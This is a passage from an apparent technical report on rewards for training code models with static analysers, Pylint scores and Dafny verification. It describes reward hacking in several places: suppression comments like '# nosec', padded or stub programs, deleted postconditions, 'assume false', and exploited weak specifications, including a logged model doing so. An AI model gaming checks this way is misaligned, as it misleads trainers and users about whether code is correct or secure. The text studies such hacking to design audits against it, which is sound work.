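Lists of this kind are a common source of error. Lunghi and colleagues cite a study of FlowDroid, a mature taint analyser for Android apps, which produces both false alarms and misses because its fixed lists do not fit every application. Deeper analysis also takes longer. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) gives this delay as one of three reasons security analysers suit training poorly. The others are that their coverage and reliability are limited and that many need code that compiles.

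### Turning warnings into a number

Suppose the policy writes three programs for one task. Program A is complete, has 50 lines and draws two style warnings. Program B is complete, has 20 lines and draws one warning about an injection. Program C is a two-line stub that returns nothing and draws no warnings. A reference solution for the task draws the same two style warnings as A. Five simple formulas would give these rewards:

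| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or not: 1 if there are no warnings, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count: 1 − 0.1 per warning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Severity: 1 − 0.1 per style warning − 0.5 per security warning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Density: 1 − warnings per ten lines | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| New warnings only: as for severity, ignoring those in the reference | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

No formula ranks the useless stub below a complete program, because a program that does nothing gives the analyser nothing to flag. Code that doesn't parse can also look clean, so Lunghi and colleagues discard it in one of their experiments. A trainer should run the parser first and give no credit to code that fails to parse.

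Very short output may need its own penalty. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) describes training a model to write code skeletons. The maximum score is +1, but an output loses 3 points if it has fewer than 100 tokens and its length differs from the reference's by more than 25. The second condition avoids penalizing short outputs when the task only needs a short one.

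The clean-or-not rule gives a program with one unused variable the same reward as a program with twenty security holes, and it often leaves the policy nothing to learn from. If 90% of programs draw a warning, independently of each other, then 43% of groups of eight contain no clean program and produce no update. Counting warnings avoids this, but it ranks B above A despite the injection and generally favours short programs.

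Weighting by severity puts A above B. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) does the same with Bandit, lowering the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious findings. But the people who wrote the rules chose the severity labels, which may not match what matters for a task. Lunghi and colleagues showed models Semgrep's warnings while the models were writing code, and found that severity did not seem to predict whether a warning helped.

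Dividing by length removes the advantage of short programs but rewards padding. Pylint's default score works this way:

```
score = 10 − 10 · (5 · errors + warnings + refactoring + conventions) / statements
```

The score cannot fall below 0. A program with ten statements and one undefined name gets 10 − 10 × 5/10 = 5. If the policy adds ten harmless statements, the score rises to 7.5, although the program still crashes when it reaches the undefined name. A missing docstring, which has no effect on what the program does, lowers the ten-statement version's score by 1 point.

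Counting only new warnings helps most when a task requires something that a rule forbids. In BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks, each server has to accept connections from any network address so that the tests can reach it, and Semgrep has a rule against this. If the reference solution also triggers the rule, the policy isn't penalized for following the instructions. Nor is a policy that edits an existing project penalized for old code. But the policy also isn't penalized for repeating a real defect in the reference. And because two programs rarely match line by line, the trainer has to match warnings by rule.

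Without such a correction, the policy may learn to avoid anything the rules mention. When Lunghi and colleagues gave models the warning about network addresses, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. These models were only given advice, not trained, but a reward for clean code would encourage the same behavior.

The policy can also silence the analyser with comments. `# nosec` switches off Bandit for a line, `# pylint: disable=all` does the same for Pylint, and `# type: ignore` hides an error from mypy. The trainer should remove these comments before the analysis or configure the tools to ignore them. Even without such comments, the policy can avoid most type errors by annotating everything as `Any`, which is compatible with every type. It can also leave out annotations, because by default mypy does not check the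 body of a function that has none. Stricter settings can forbid both.

### How often analysers are wrong

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgement on 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised. Each task targeted one type of weakness, which reviewers found in 39% of the programs.

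Lunghi and colleagues evaluated the static analysers Semgrep and Bandit on working programs that three models wrote for three sets of Python tasks. SecEvalPlus comes with security tests, and BaxBench launches real attacks against the running server. RiskyPy contains tasks chosen because analysers tend to raise warnings on them, and a language model judged whether each RiskyPy program was secure.

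If a program loses its reward whenever the analyser flags it, then J, the measure from the previous section, equals the share of insecure programs flagged minus the share of secure programs flagged. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures. The rows for Semgrep and Bandit combined cover programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models.

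| Analyser and programs | Insecure programs | Insecure programs flagged | Flagged programs that are insecure | Secure programs flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, GPT-4o programs | 39% | 34% | 67% | 11% | 0.23 |
| Semgrep, GPT-4o programs | 39% | 54% | 52% | 32% | 0.22 |
| Semgrep and Bandit, SecEvalPlus | 62% | 4% | 75% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Semgrep and Bandit, BaxBench | 41% | 32% | 39% | 36% | −0.03 |
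| Semgrep and Bandit, RiskyPy | 46% | 94% | 48% | 86% | 0.08 |

CodeQL misses more and raises fewer false alarms than Semgrep, but the two have almost the same J. In all five rows, J is far below the 0.7 of the example test suite in the previous section. On SecEvalPlus, nearly every program is clean, so a reward for clean code would rarely distinguish one rollout from another. On RiskyPy the analysers flag most programs whether or not they are secure. The value for BaxBench is too close to zero to show that the reward would make programs less secure, but it gives no reason to expect improvement.

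These values are only a rough guide to training, because an analyser repeats its errors, as a test suite does. Firouzi and Ghafari discuss a GPT-4o program that was supposed to redirect visitors only to `example.com`, but its check could let through `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to `evil.com`. Neither analyser flagged the program, and GPT-4o often produced this code.

Other studies report different error rates, partly because they measure different things. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), an expert reviewed individual warnings on model-written projects and confirmed 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's. The expert confirmed a warning if the flagged code was a genuine example of the weakness, which is an easier standard to meet than a successful attack on the whole program. The audit did not measure how many vulnerabilities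 the tools missed. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports that CodeQL had an average precision of 62.5% and found 28.4% of vulnerabilities, close to Firouzi and Ghafari's result.

Even experts disagree about what counts as secure. Two experts labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues and agreed on only 33. The language model used as judge agreed with each expert on about 73% of the programs, so the RiskyPy row is quite uncertain. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but they looked for only one named weakness per program, so some of the apparent false alarms in their data may be real defects of another kind.

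Lunghi and colleagues also tested what happens when models try to satisfy an analyser. On RiskyPy, they compared four ways of giving warnings to each of the three models. In all 12 combinations, the share of programs that worked and drew no warnings rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and that the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two. In one combination, the share of programs that drew warnings fell from 74% to 1.4%, but 52% of the final programs drew no warnings and did not work. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that apparent security progress can also diverge from held-out results under reinforcement learning.

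A trainer can reduce these problems by choosing rules individually. Only 11 of the 225 Semgrep rules ever interrupted a model in one of the four methods. The rule that recommends a safer XML parser fixed more programs than it broke for two of the three models, probably because the repair is a simple substitution. A rule against `eval`, which runs text as code, helped DeepSeek but broke more programs than it fixed for the two weaker models, since removing `eval` often means restructuring the program.

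### Training on static checks

RLCF, an early system from *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023), trained Java models without running any tests. It first ran the compiler and additional static checks on each program. If a program failed, the system cut it off at the first error and gave a reward of −1 there, so the policy was not penalized for the code that followed. If the program passed, a second model compared it with a reference solution and tried to tell which of the two a person had written. The policy received a higher reward when its program looked like the human one.

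Jain and colleagues say they needed the comparison because a policy could otherwise avoid errors by ending the program immediately. They also trained a model on the compiler's result alone. When asked to print "bust" or "win" depending on the sum of three numbers, that model wrote nonsense that passed every static check.

The next table shows results for CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, on a set of basic Java problems. The percentages are for single attempts.

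| Further training | Programs that compile | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 4.5% |
| Imitating more Java code | 66.2% | 5.2% |
| Reward for compiling only | 72.4% | 3.6% |
| RLCF | 71.8% | 5.1% |

The compile-only reward led the model to write more programs that compiled, but not more that were correct. RLCF avoided the loss, but on a single attempt this model did no better with it than with imitating more Java. The benefit was clearer for a larger model, CodeT5, whose pass rate rose from 4.2% to 6.3% with RLCF, compared with 4.7% with imitation and no change with the compile-only reward.

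Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) directly compared static checking with tests in *Beyond Execution*. Of the eight earlier systems they list, only RLSQM, which trains models to write unit tests, had used static checking as a reward. They trained two diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. Such models fill in a sequence of blanks over many passes instead of writing from left to right.

Each run used one of five rewards. The format reward checks only that the output contains extractable code, and the syntax reward checks that this code parses. The static reward is the Pylint score divided by 10, provided the code parses. The similarity reward compares the code's tokens and syntax tree with those of a reference solution, and the test reward is the fraction of tests passed. Ouyang and colleagues used GRPO-style training with ten rollouts per task, on tasks that an existing model rarely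 solved. They evaluated each model on HumanEval, MBPP and the harder LiveCodeBench, and counted a task as solved only if three separate attempts all passed.

| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: MBPP | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: MBPP | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
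| Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

With DiffuCoder, the Pylint reward beat the test reward by 13.2 points on HumanEval, but by only 0.9 on MBPP and 0.6 on LiveCodeBench. With Dream-Coder, it gained 1.8 points on HumanEval and made almost no difference on MBPP. On LiveCodeBench it scored 4.0, about half the score of the format, syntax and similarity rewards. The Pylint reward also made DiffuCoder's rollouts about 9% faster, since there were no tests to run.

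Static analysis ignores the task, but it can be a better reward than tests when programs rarely pass them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards on execution whenever possible but notes that such feedback is often sparse. DiffuCoder's test reward stayed near zero throughout training, so most groups contained little or no difference to learn from. Programs that all fail their tests can still have different Pylint scores.

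Those differences can help if the analyser penalises mistakes that also cause failures. Suppose 40% of a policy's programs use an undefined name and always fail, while 10% of the others pass. The overall pass rate is 0.6 × 10% = 6%. If the Pylint reward cuts the share with undefined names to 10%, the pass rate rises to 0.9 × 10% = 9%, although the policy has learned nothing about the tasks. Removing every undefined name would raise the pass rate only to 10%. After that, the reward can improve only features that don't affect the test results.

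This explanation fits DiffuCoder's HumanEval result, but the 13-point gap could also mostly reflect damage from the test reward. The model trained with the format reward scored 65.2, and the remaining 1.9 points amount to three of HumanEval's 164 problems. Producing output that code can be extracted from requires little programming skill. In DiffuCoder's training, the format reward quickly approached 1, after which the policy could learn almost nothing from it. The format-trained model may therefore have stayed close to its starting point, and if so, the starting model could already have scored around 65. Ouyang and colleagues can't rule this out because they give no score for the models before reinforcement learning.

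The syntax reward doesn't fit this account well, because it is also easy to satisfy but left DiffuCoder at 52.0. Chance may be part of the reason, since each result comes from one training run. A run that added the format reward to the test reward gives some idea of how large the effects of chance can be. Once every rollout earns the full format reward, GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean, so the run should have ended close to the one with tests alone. Instead, it scored 48.0 on HumanEval and 8.9 on LiveCodeBench, about six points lower on each. Differences of one or two points are therefore weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

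The scoring rule may also exaggerate the gap. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, a 7-point gap in success per attempt (81% versus 88%) would become a 15-point gap in tasks solved three times in a row (53% versus 68%). The exaggeration is likely smaller, because Ouyang and colleagues sampled with little randomness, which probably made the attempts much alike. Still, a reward can raise the score just by making the model more consistent.

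The results also do not show which part of the Pylint score mattered. The score combines errors that can crash a program with complaints about naming and documentation. Comparing a run that rewarded only the absence of errors with one that rewarded only style would help show whether the code became better or just tidier.

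## Preparing formal verification as a reward

Passing a verifier is stronger evidence that code is correct than passing a test suite. But a model that is just starting to write proofs rarely passes, and it can also pass by changing the claim it has to prove.

### How Dafny checks an array search

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The method below, adapted from an example by Ma and colleagues, returns the first position where a number occurs in an array, counting from 0. If the number does not occur, the method returns the array's length.

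```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= a.Length
  ensures pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == target
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> a[k] != target
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= pos <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> a[k] != target
  {
    if a[pos] == target { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

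The three `ensures` lines are postconditions, and together they form the specification. The first puts the result between 0 and the array's length. The second guarantees that if the result is less than the length, the target is at that position (`==>` means "implies"), and the third that the target does not occur anywhere earlier. A specification can also have preconditions, written with `requires`, which limit the inputs that the method must handle.

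Dropping a postcondition can make the specification nearly useless. Without the second postcondition, a method could always return 0 and still satisfy the specification, because no position comes before 0. Without the third, it could always return the array's length.

The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations and have no effect when the program runs. A loop invariant must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The array can have any length, so Dafny cannot check the passes one by one. It considers a single arbitrary pass and assumes that the invariants hold at its start. This gives the following proof obligations:

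1. Both invariants hold before the loop, when `pos` is 0.
2. During a pass, `a[pos]` lies inside the array.
3. If `a[pos]` is not the target, both invariants still hold after `pos` increases by 1.
4. If `a[pos]` is the target, the method returns and all three postconditions hold.
5. If the loop runs to the end, `pos` equals the array's length. The second postcondition then requires nothing, and the third follows from the second invariant.
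6. The loop eventually stops, because `a.Length - pos` shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below 0.

For each obligation, the SMT solver looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the obligation.

If a programmer deletes the second invariant, the method still works, but Dafny no longer has any information about the positions the loop has passed. It cannot prove the third postcondition, so it rejects a correct program.

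### Why a pass-or-fail reward is not enough

Suppose the policy has to write both the code and the invariants for this method. Of four rollouts, one does not compile, two contain serious mistakes, and the fourth is correct except for one missing invariant. A reward of 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise gives all four a score of 0, including the nearly finished proof, so GRPO makes no update.

The policy can also get a proof without solving the original task. It could delete the third postcondition and always return the array's length, add `requires a.Length == 0` to limit the method to empty arrays, or write `assume false;` at the start of the method. Dafny accepts assumptions without proof, and every claim follows from a false assumption, so any code after that line will verify.

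Ma and colleagues designed a reward that addresses both problems. It gives partial credit for unfinished proofs, and it checks separately whether the policy has changed the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove.

### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

When verification fails, Dafny lists the obligations it could not prove. Ma and colleagues sort these failures into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called methods, safety conditions such as array bounds, invariants, and termination. For each category c, they count the obligations that the task requires, N_c, and the failures in the submitted program, e_c. The obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average:

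```
r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
Ω   = sum of w_c · r_c  /  sum of w_c     (categories with N_c > 0)
```

When the policy writes the code as well as the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task requires three postconditions and two preconditions, and a program fails one of each. Then Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2) / 1.5 = 0.61. A program that does not compile gets 0, because it would otherwise have no failures to count.

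The task sets the counts N_c, and the policy's submission can't change them. Otherwise, a policy whose program had two of four obligations proved could add four lines of `invariant true`, which are trivial to prove, and raise its ratio from 2/4 to 6/8. The unequal weights prevent a similar problem. Ma and colleagues found that, under equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and an unproved postcondition scored about as well as one whose postcondition was proved for a simple case.

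Partial credit still measures progress on the proof, which is not always progress on the program. Suppose the array search's three postconditions are the only obligations that count. The verifier can prove two of them for a method that always returns the array's length, so that method scores 0.67. A correct search without its second invariant scores no higher, because the verifier can't prove the third postcondition for it either. Partial credit for tests has a similar problem, since it can reward a function that always returns nothing.

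Ma and colleagues use a finer measure for annotation repair, a task in which the policy receives correct code and writes only the annotations. They hide the annotations of a reference proof from the policy and check whether the policy's own annotations are strong enough to prove each one. In the array search, one of the hidden annotations could be that the target is absent from all earlier positions, and a policy that wrote only `invariant true` would fail because that is too weak to prove it.

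Ma and colleagues insert each probe as a separate assertion rather than an extra invariant. Dafny assumes every invariant at the start of a loop iteration, so it would assume the probe while trying to prove it. When they added probes as invariants alongside meaningless annotations, most of the probes passed. With separate assertions, the pass rate was about a third as high.

They also discard probes that Dafny can prove without any annotations. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, this filter removed about two-thirds of the probes and left most tasks with none. The probes therefore matter mainly for harder proofs.

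### The integrity audit

The audit first compares the submitted specification with the original. It ignores formatting and the order of independent clauses, but it rejects the program if the policy has removed, changed or added a clause. It then searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as assumptions, axioms and instructions to skip part of the program. It allows any that the task's author wrote.

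The final score combines the obligation ratio with the audit:

```
score = Ω
        − 1   if the audit fails
        − 3   if the program contains an unproved assumption or similar shortcut
        + 2   if the program verifies and passes the audit
```

This produces the following order:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Unfinished proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
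| Proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that relies on a forbidden shortcut | −2 or less |

A complete proof can score less than 3 if it takes a different approach from the reference proof and fails some hidden probes. Because of the gaps between the ranges, partial credit cannot make up for cheating, although a proof of a changed specification and an attempt that proves nothing can both score 0.

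The next table compares this score with a reward based only on the verifier's verdict. It uses an assumed score of 0.67 for the unfinished proof and the highest score in its range for each cheating program.

| Rollout | Verifier only: reward, advantage | With audit and partial credit: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct search, complete proof | 1, +0.58 | 3, +1.45 |
| Correct search, one invariant missing | 0, −1.73 | 0.67, +0.14 |
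| Third postcondition deleted | 1, +0.58 | 0, −0.23 |
| `assume false` added | 1, +0.58 | −2, −1.35 |

With the verifier alone, training penalises only the unfinished proof and encourages both forms of cheating.

Such cheating occurs in practice. In one logged attempt, the model submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit detected the missing specification and the attempt scored −0.6. The model then restored the program and completed a real proof.

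Another task had a specification that no program could satisfy. It required a perfect square strictly between two numbers whenever they were more than 2 apart, but no perfect square lies strictly between 4 and 8. The model detected this and added `assume false`. Dafny reported success again, and the audit lowered the score to −3. The penalty was right, but the task should not have been in the collection.

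Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, the share fell to nearly zero during training. The model may still have cheated, because the search for forbidden shortcuts relies on a list. If Dafny had a shortcut that wasn't on the list, the audit would miss it and the policy would receive the full bonus.

### Results on Dafny programs

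Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task. In each rollout, the model had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its report, execute the program and submit revisions. The best submission determined the reward.

For code generation, where the model wrote both code and proof, Ma and colleagues also gave it an assistant, a separate model they had trained on annotation repair and then frozen. The assistant rewrote the annotations in each submission, and each rollout received the better of its scores before and after the rewrite.

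The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench programs that verified and passed the audit.

| Training | Code generation (124 programs) | Annotation repair (129 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| 1 for an audited proof, otherwise 0 | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Partial credit, penalties and bonus | 93.5% | 76.7% |

In code generation, the full reward produced 116 verified programs, compared with 88 for the binary reward. In annotation repair, the difference was only two programs.

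Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage in code generation to groups in which every attempt fails, where a binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from. That is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why annotation repair benefited so little. The untrained model solved about two-thirds of the programs in both tasks, so such groups may not have been much more common in code generation.

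The two runs also differ in more than partial credit. The binary reward gives 0 to both cheating and honest failure, while the full reward penalises cheating. The assistant in the binary run had also learned from a binary reward, but this probably matters less, because training with the full reward reached 88.7% without an assistant. A run with partial credit but no extra penalties would show how much each part contributes.

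For every run, Ma and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out programs, so all the trained results are somewhat too high. That bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 programs. The four smaller models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gained 8 to 13 percentage points in code generation and finished at 27% to 53%.

The largest model also improved on programs outside DafnyBench. On a Dafny version of HumanEval, its success rate in code generation rose from 67.9% to 92.4%. On a Rust version that uses a different verifier, Verus, the rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although the model had trained only on Dafny.

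### Proofs and patches for real projects

SWE-Proof pairs each of the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified with a separate Python program that models how a fix should behave. The Nagini verifier checks this program. The specifications refer to concepts from the issue's project.

Ma and colleagues report that training raised the share of verified programs from 56.3% to 100% in code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% in annotation repair. They say they evaluated the complete held-out sets, which contain 109 and 58 programs respectively. But no whole number of programs out of 109 gives 56.3%, and none out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%. All four percentages match whole numbers out of 32 (18, 32, 1 and 22), so the evaluation may have used only 32 programs per task.

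If so, a perfect score is less impressive, because a model with a true success rate of 90% would solve all 32 programs about 3% of the time. The reported gain from the assistant, from 87.5% to 100%, would be four programs. The comparison with other models is also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 95.4% matches 104 programs out of 109, but Opus 4.7's score of 97.3% doesn't match a whole number of programs out of either 109 or 32. The improvement in annotation repair would still be large, at 21 programs out of 32.

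A second experiment also required the model to fix the project itself, so each submission contained a verified Nagini program and a patch to the repository. The project's tests, which the model never saw, determined the reward for the patch. With the assistant, the share of held-out issues that the model resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. These percentages fit a set of 109 issues, with the number resolved rising from 65 to 79.

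The proof in this experiment covers only the Nagini program. A model could prove that program correct and still write a faulty patch, which is why the tests are needed. Training directly rewarded passing those tests, so the improvement does not show that writing proofs helped the model fix issues. Finding out would require a run with the same tests and no proof task.

Ma and colleagues compared runs with and without the assistant. Without it, the share of resolved issues started at 62.4%, peaked at 68.8% and ended at 63.3%, with no significant trend. With it, the share rose significantly and was highest at the final evaluation. This suggests that the assistant helped, but they did only one run of each kind, and each evaluation had a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

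### When the specification is weak

The audit protects the original specification, but that specification may be weak. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models on Dafny versions of programming problems and saw the verified reward rise from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this gain came from models exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs. An integrity audit would not have caught this, because the models did not need to change any clause. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again with several turns per attempt, the pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

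Good specifications take a long time to write. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs. One alternative is to let a model write the specifications. Yan and colleagues gave their models working Dafny code and asked for a specification and the annotations needed to prove that the code meets it.

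When the reward depended only on verification, the models learned to leave anything difficult to prove out of their specifications. The extreme case is `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The verification rate rose during training, but the quality of the specifications kept falling.

Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny has to prove two further claims:

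```
reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

The first check ensures that the new specification covers every input the reference covers, and the second ensures that it guarantees at least as much about the result. If the reference for the array search contains all three postconditions, a specification that contains only the first would fail the second check. The code must still satisfy the new specification, because otherwise a model could write `ensures false`, which implies every postcondition.

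With the extra reward, quality stopped falling, but the verification rate was slightly lower. Yan and colleagues tested their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on 300 programs that combined several functions. After supervised training, 8.3% of its specifications (25) verified and 4.7% (14) were at least as strong as the reference. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 14.0% (42) and 7.7% (23).

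The references came from language models and could be weak. Once a new specification implies the reference, this reward provides no further training signal. The solver may also fail to prove that a specification is stronger even when it is.

### Testing a specification with wrong answers

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used tests to measure how much a specification rules out. A language model suggests inputs for a method, and the system runs the method to find the true outputs. The model then suggests wrong outputs for those inputs. Because the methods are deterministic, the code can never produce these input-output pairs, so a precise specification should reject them.

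One of their examples is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Specification A says that for any non-empty array, the result is at least as large as every element. Specification B adds that the result must be one of the elements. Both verify, but they reject different wrong answers:

| Input | True output | Wrong output | Specification A | Specification B |
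|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The reward gives 0.05 for output that contains usable code, 0.15 for code that compiles, 0.30 for verification, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the share of wrong answers the specification rejects. Specification A earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 and specification B earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.875. To earn the full reward, the policy would also have to specify the result for an empty array. Any specification that contains `ensures true` or `requires false` gets 0, as does any program with an assumption or altered code.

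Huang and colleagues compared this reward with one modelled on Re:Form. They started from the same supervised models and tested them on 232 programs. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per program.

| Training | Verified | Wrong answers rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Reference-based reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
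| Wrong-answer reward | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

Huang and colleagues report relative gains over supervised training of 50% for verification and 26% for wrong answers rejected. In both cases the absolute gain is 5.6 percentage points. Most of the programs still had no verified specification. The last column is useful because that measure improved even though the wrong-answer reward did not train the model on it directly.

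Demanding stronger specifications led to more successful proofs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to programs with several methods. When one method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's specification, not its code. If that specification is too weak, Dafny cannot prove the calling method.

Experiments with a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed that the reward needs both verification and wrong-answer tests. Without the wrong-answer tests, the share of wrong answers rejected on a single attempt fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the verification requirement, it rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. A trivial specification can satisfy either signal alone. `ensures true` passes the verifier, and `ensures false` rejects every answer, right or wrong. To pass both checks, a specification has to allow what the code does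 and exclude at least some of what it doesn't do.

The two rewards also differ in when they stop being useful. One method in the study searches a list for an item with a given name. Its reference specification only required a matching item to exist when the method returned true, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The model trained with the reference-based reward added the converse, that the method must return true when an item matches, but only for the first item in the list. This specification was stronger than the reference and earned full credit, although it rejected only five of the eight wrong answers. The model trained on wrong answers extended the requirement to the whole list, and its specification rejected all eight.

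A specification can pass every test and still have a gap that the tests don't cover. The method also treats the code's behaviour as correct. If the code has a bug, the true output in each test reflects the bug, and the policy gets the highest reward by describing the bug precisely.

A specification based on what the method is evidently supposed to do can expose such bugs. In a small study, Yan and colleagues' model wrote specifications for six Python-style programs with typical errors. Dafny verified three of the programs against their specifications but could not verify the other three, because their code was wrong. A reward for verification would have penalised the model for those three useful specifications.

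### What a proof leaves out

The array search could scan the array a thousand times before answering and still satisfy all three postconditions of its strong specification. Dafny proves that the loop ends, but not how quickly. A trainer who cares about speed or memory has to measure them by running the program.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. Dafny's `int` type has no largest value, so a proof that uses `int` does not rule out overflow if somebody rewrites the method with 32-bit integers. When a team verifies a model of its software, as in SWE-Proof, the model and the software may differ. Tan describes how Amazon Web Services dealt with this for Cedar, a language for access rules. The company wrote a formal specification in Lean, a system for checking proofs, and tested the specification extensively against the production Rust code.

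The specification may also describe behavior the user did not want. Suppose the program that calls the array search expects −1 when the number is missing. The search returns the array's length, and the calling program treats this as a valid position. Every proof obligation holds, and the verifier cannot detect the misunderstanding because the user's expectation is not in the specification. One test that searches for a missing number would reveal it.

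## Finding where the signals conflict

When two signals disagree about a program, a trainer needs to know why before deciding how to combine them. "Conflict" can mean three things.

Signals may conflict because one of them is wrong. In the user lookup from the first section, program C checks that the visitor's string contains only letters and digits before pasting it into the query. The program passes its tests, but the analyser reports an injection that cannot happen. The trainer should fix the analyser's rules.

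Both signals may be correct, but about different properties. Program B also passes its tests and triggers a warning, but it has no check. The tests correctly show that it finds ordinary users, and the analyser correctly reports that an attacker could change the query. In this case, the trainer should keep both signals as they are.

The signals may also conflict in training, even if both are correct. Suppose programs that paste strings into queries pass slightly more tests, because there are fewer details to get wrong. A reward based only on tests will then make injection vulnerabilities more common. This conflict can't be found by examining a single program, because it lies in how the policy changes during training.

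### The eight patterns of verdicts

Three signals that each accept or reject a program can produce eight combinations of results. In the table, a program passes the analyser if it produces no warnings, and passes the verifier if the verifier finds a proof. The trainer should record timeouts separately, since they are only weak evidence against a program.

| Tests | Analyser | Verifier | Likeliest explanations | Next check |
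|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The program is good, or all three signals miss the same defect | Inspect a few by hand and run extra tests |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The proof lacks an annotation, or the program fails on an untested input | Read the failed obligation and try to build a failing input from it |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The warning is a false alarm, or the specification leaves out the flagged property | Check whether the specification covers that property |
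| Pass | Fail | Fail | The program has a defect that the tests miss, or it is correct but hard to analyse | Turn the warning into an input and run it |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The specification is too weak, or a test is wrong | Run the failing test on a reference solution |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The program has an ordinary bug that no analyser rule covers | Confirm that the test and the obligation concern the same behaviour |
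| Fail | Fail | Pass | The specification covers very little, or the policy has tampered with it | Compare the specification with the original and look for unproved assumptions |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The program is bad, or the test environment is broken | Run a reference solution in the same environment |

Program B passes its tests but fails the analyser and the verifier. Program C fails only the analyser. Without the verifier, B and C would get identical results, although B is dangerous and C is safe. Program D, which misspells a column name, fails only its tests.

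### What a warning adds to a passed test

Bayes' theorem shows how likely a program is to be bad if it passes its tests but draws a warning. The error rates here are invented. Suppose 30% of the policy's programs are bad. The tests accept 20% of the bad programs and 90% of the good ones, and the analyser flags 60% of the bad programs and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 programs, this gives:

| | Bad | Good |
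|---|---|---|
| All programs | 300 | 700 |
| Pass the tests | 60 | 630 |
| Pass the tests and draw a warning | 36 | 126 |

The theorem does the same calculation with probabilities:

```
P(bad | pass, warning) = 0.3 · 0.2 · 0.6 / (0.3 · 0.2 · 0.6 + 0.7 · 0.9 · 0.2)
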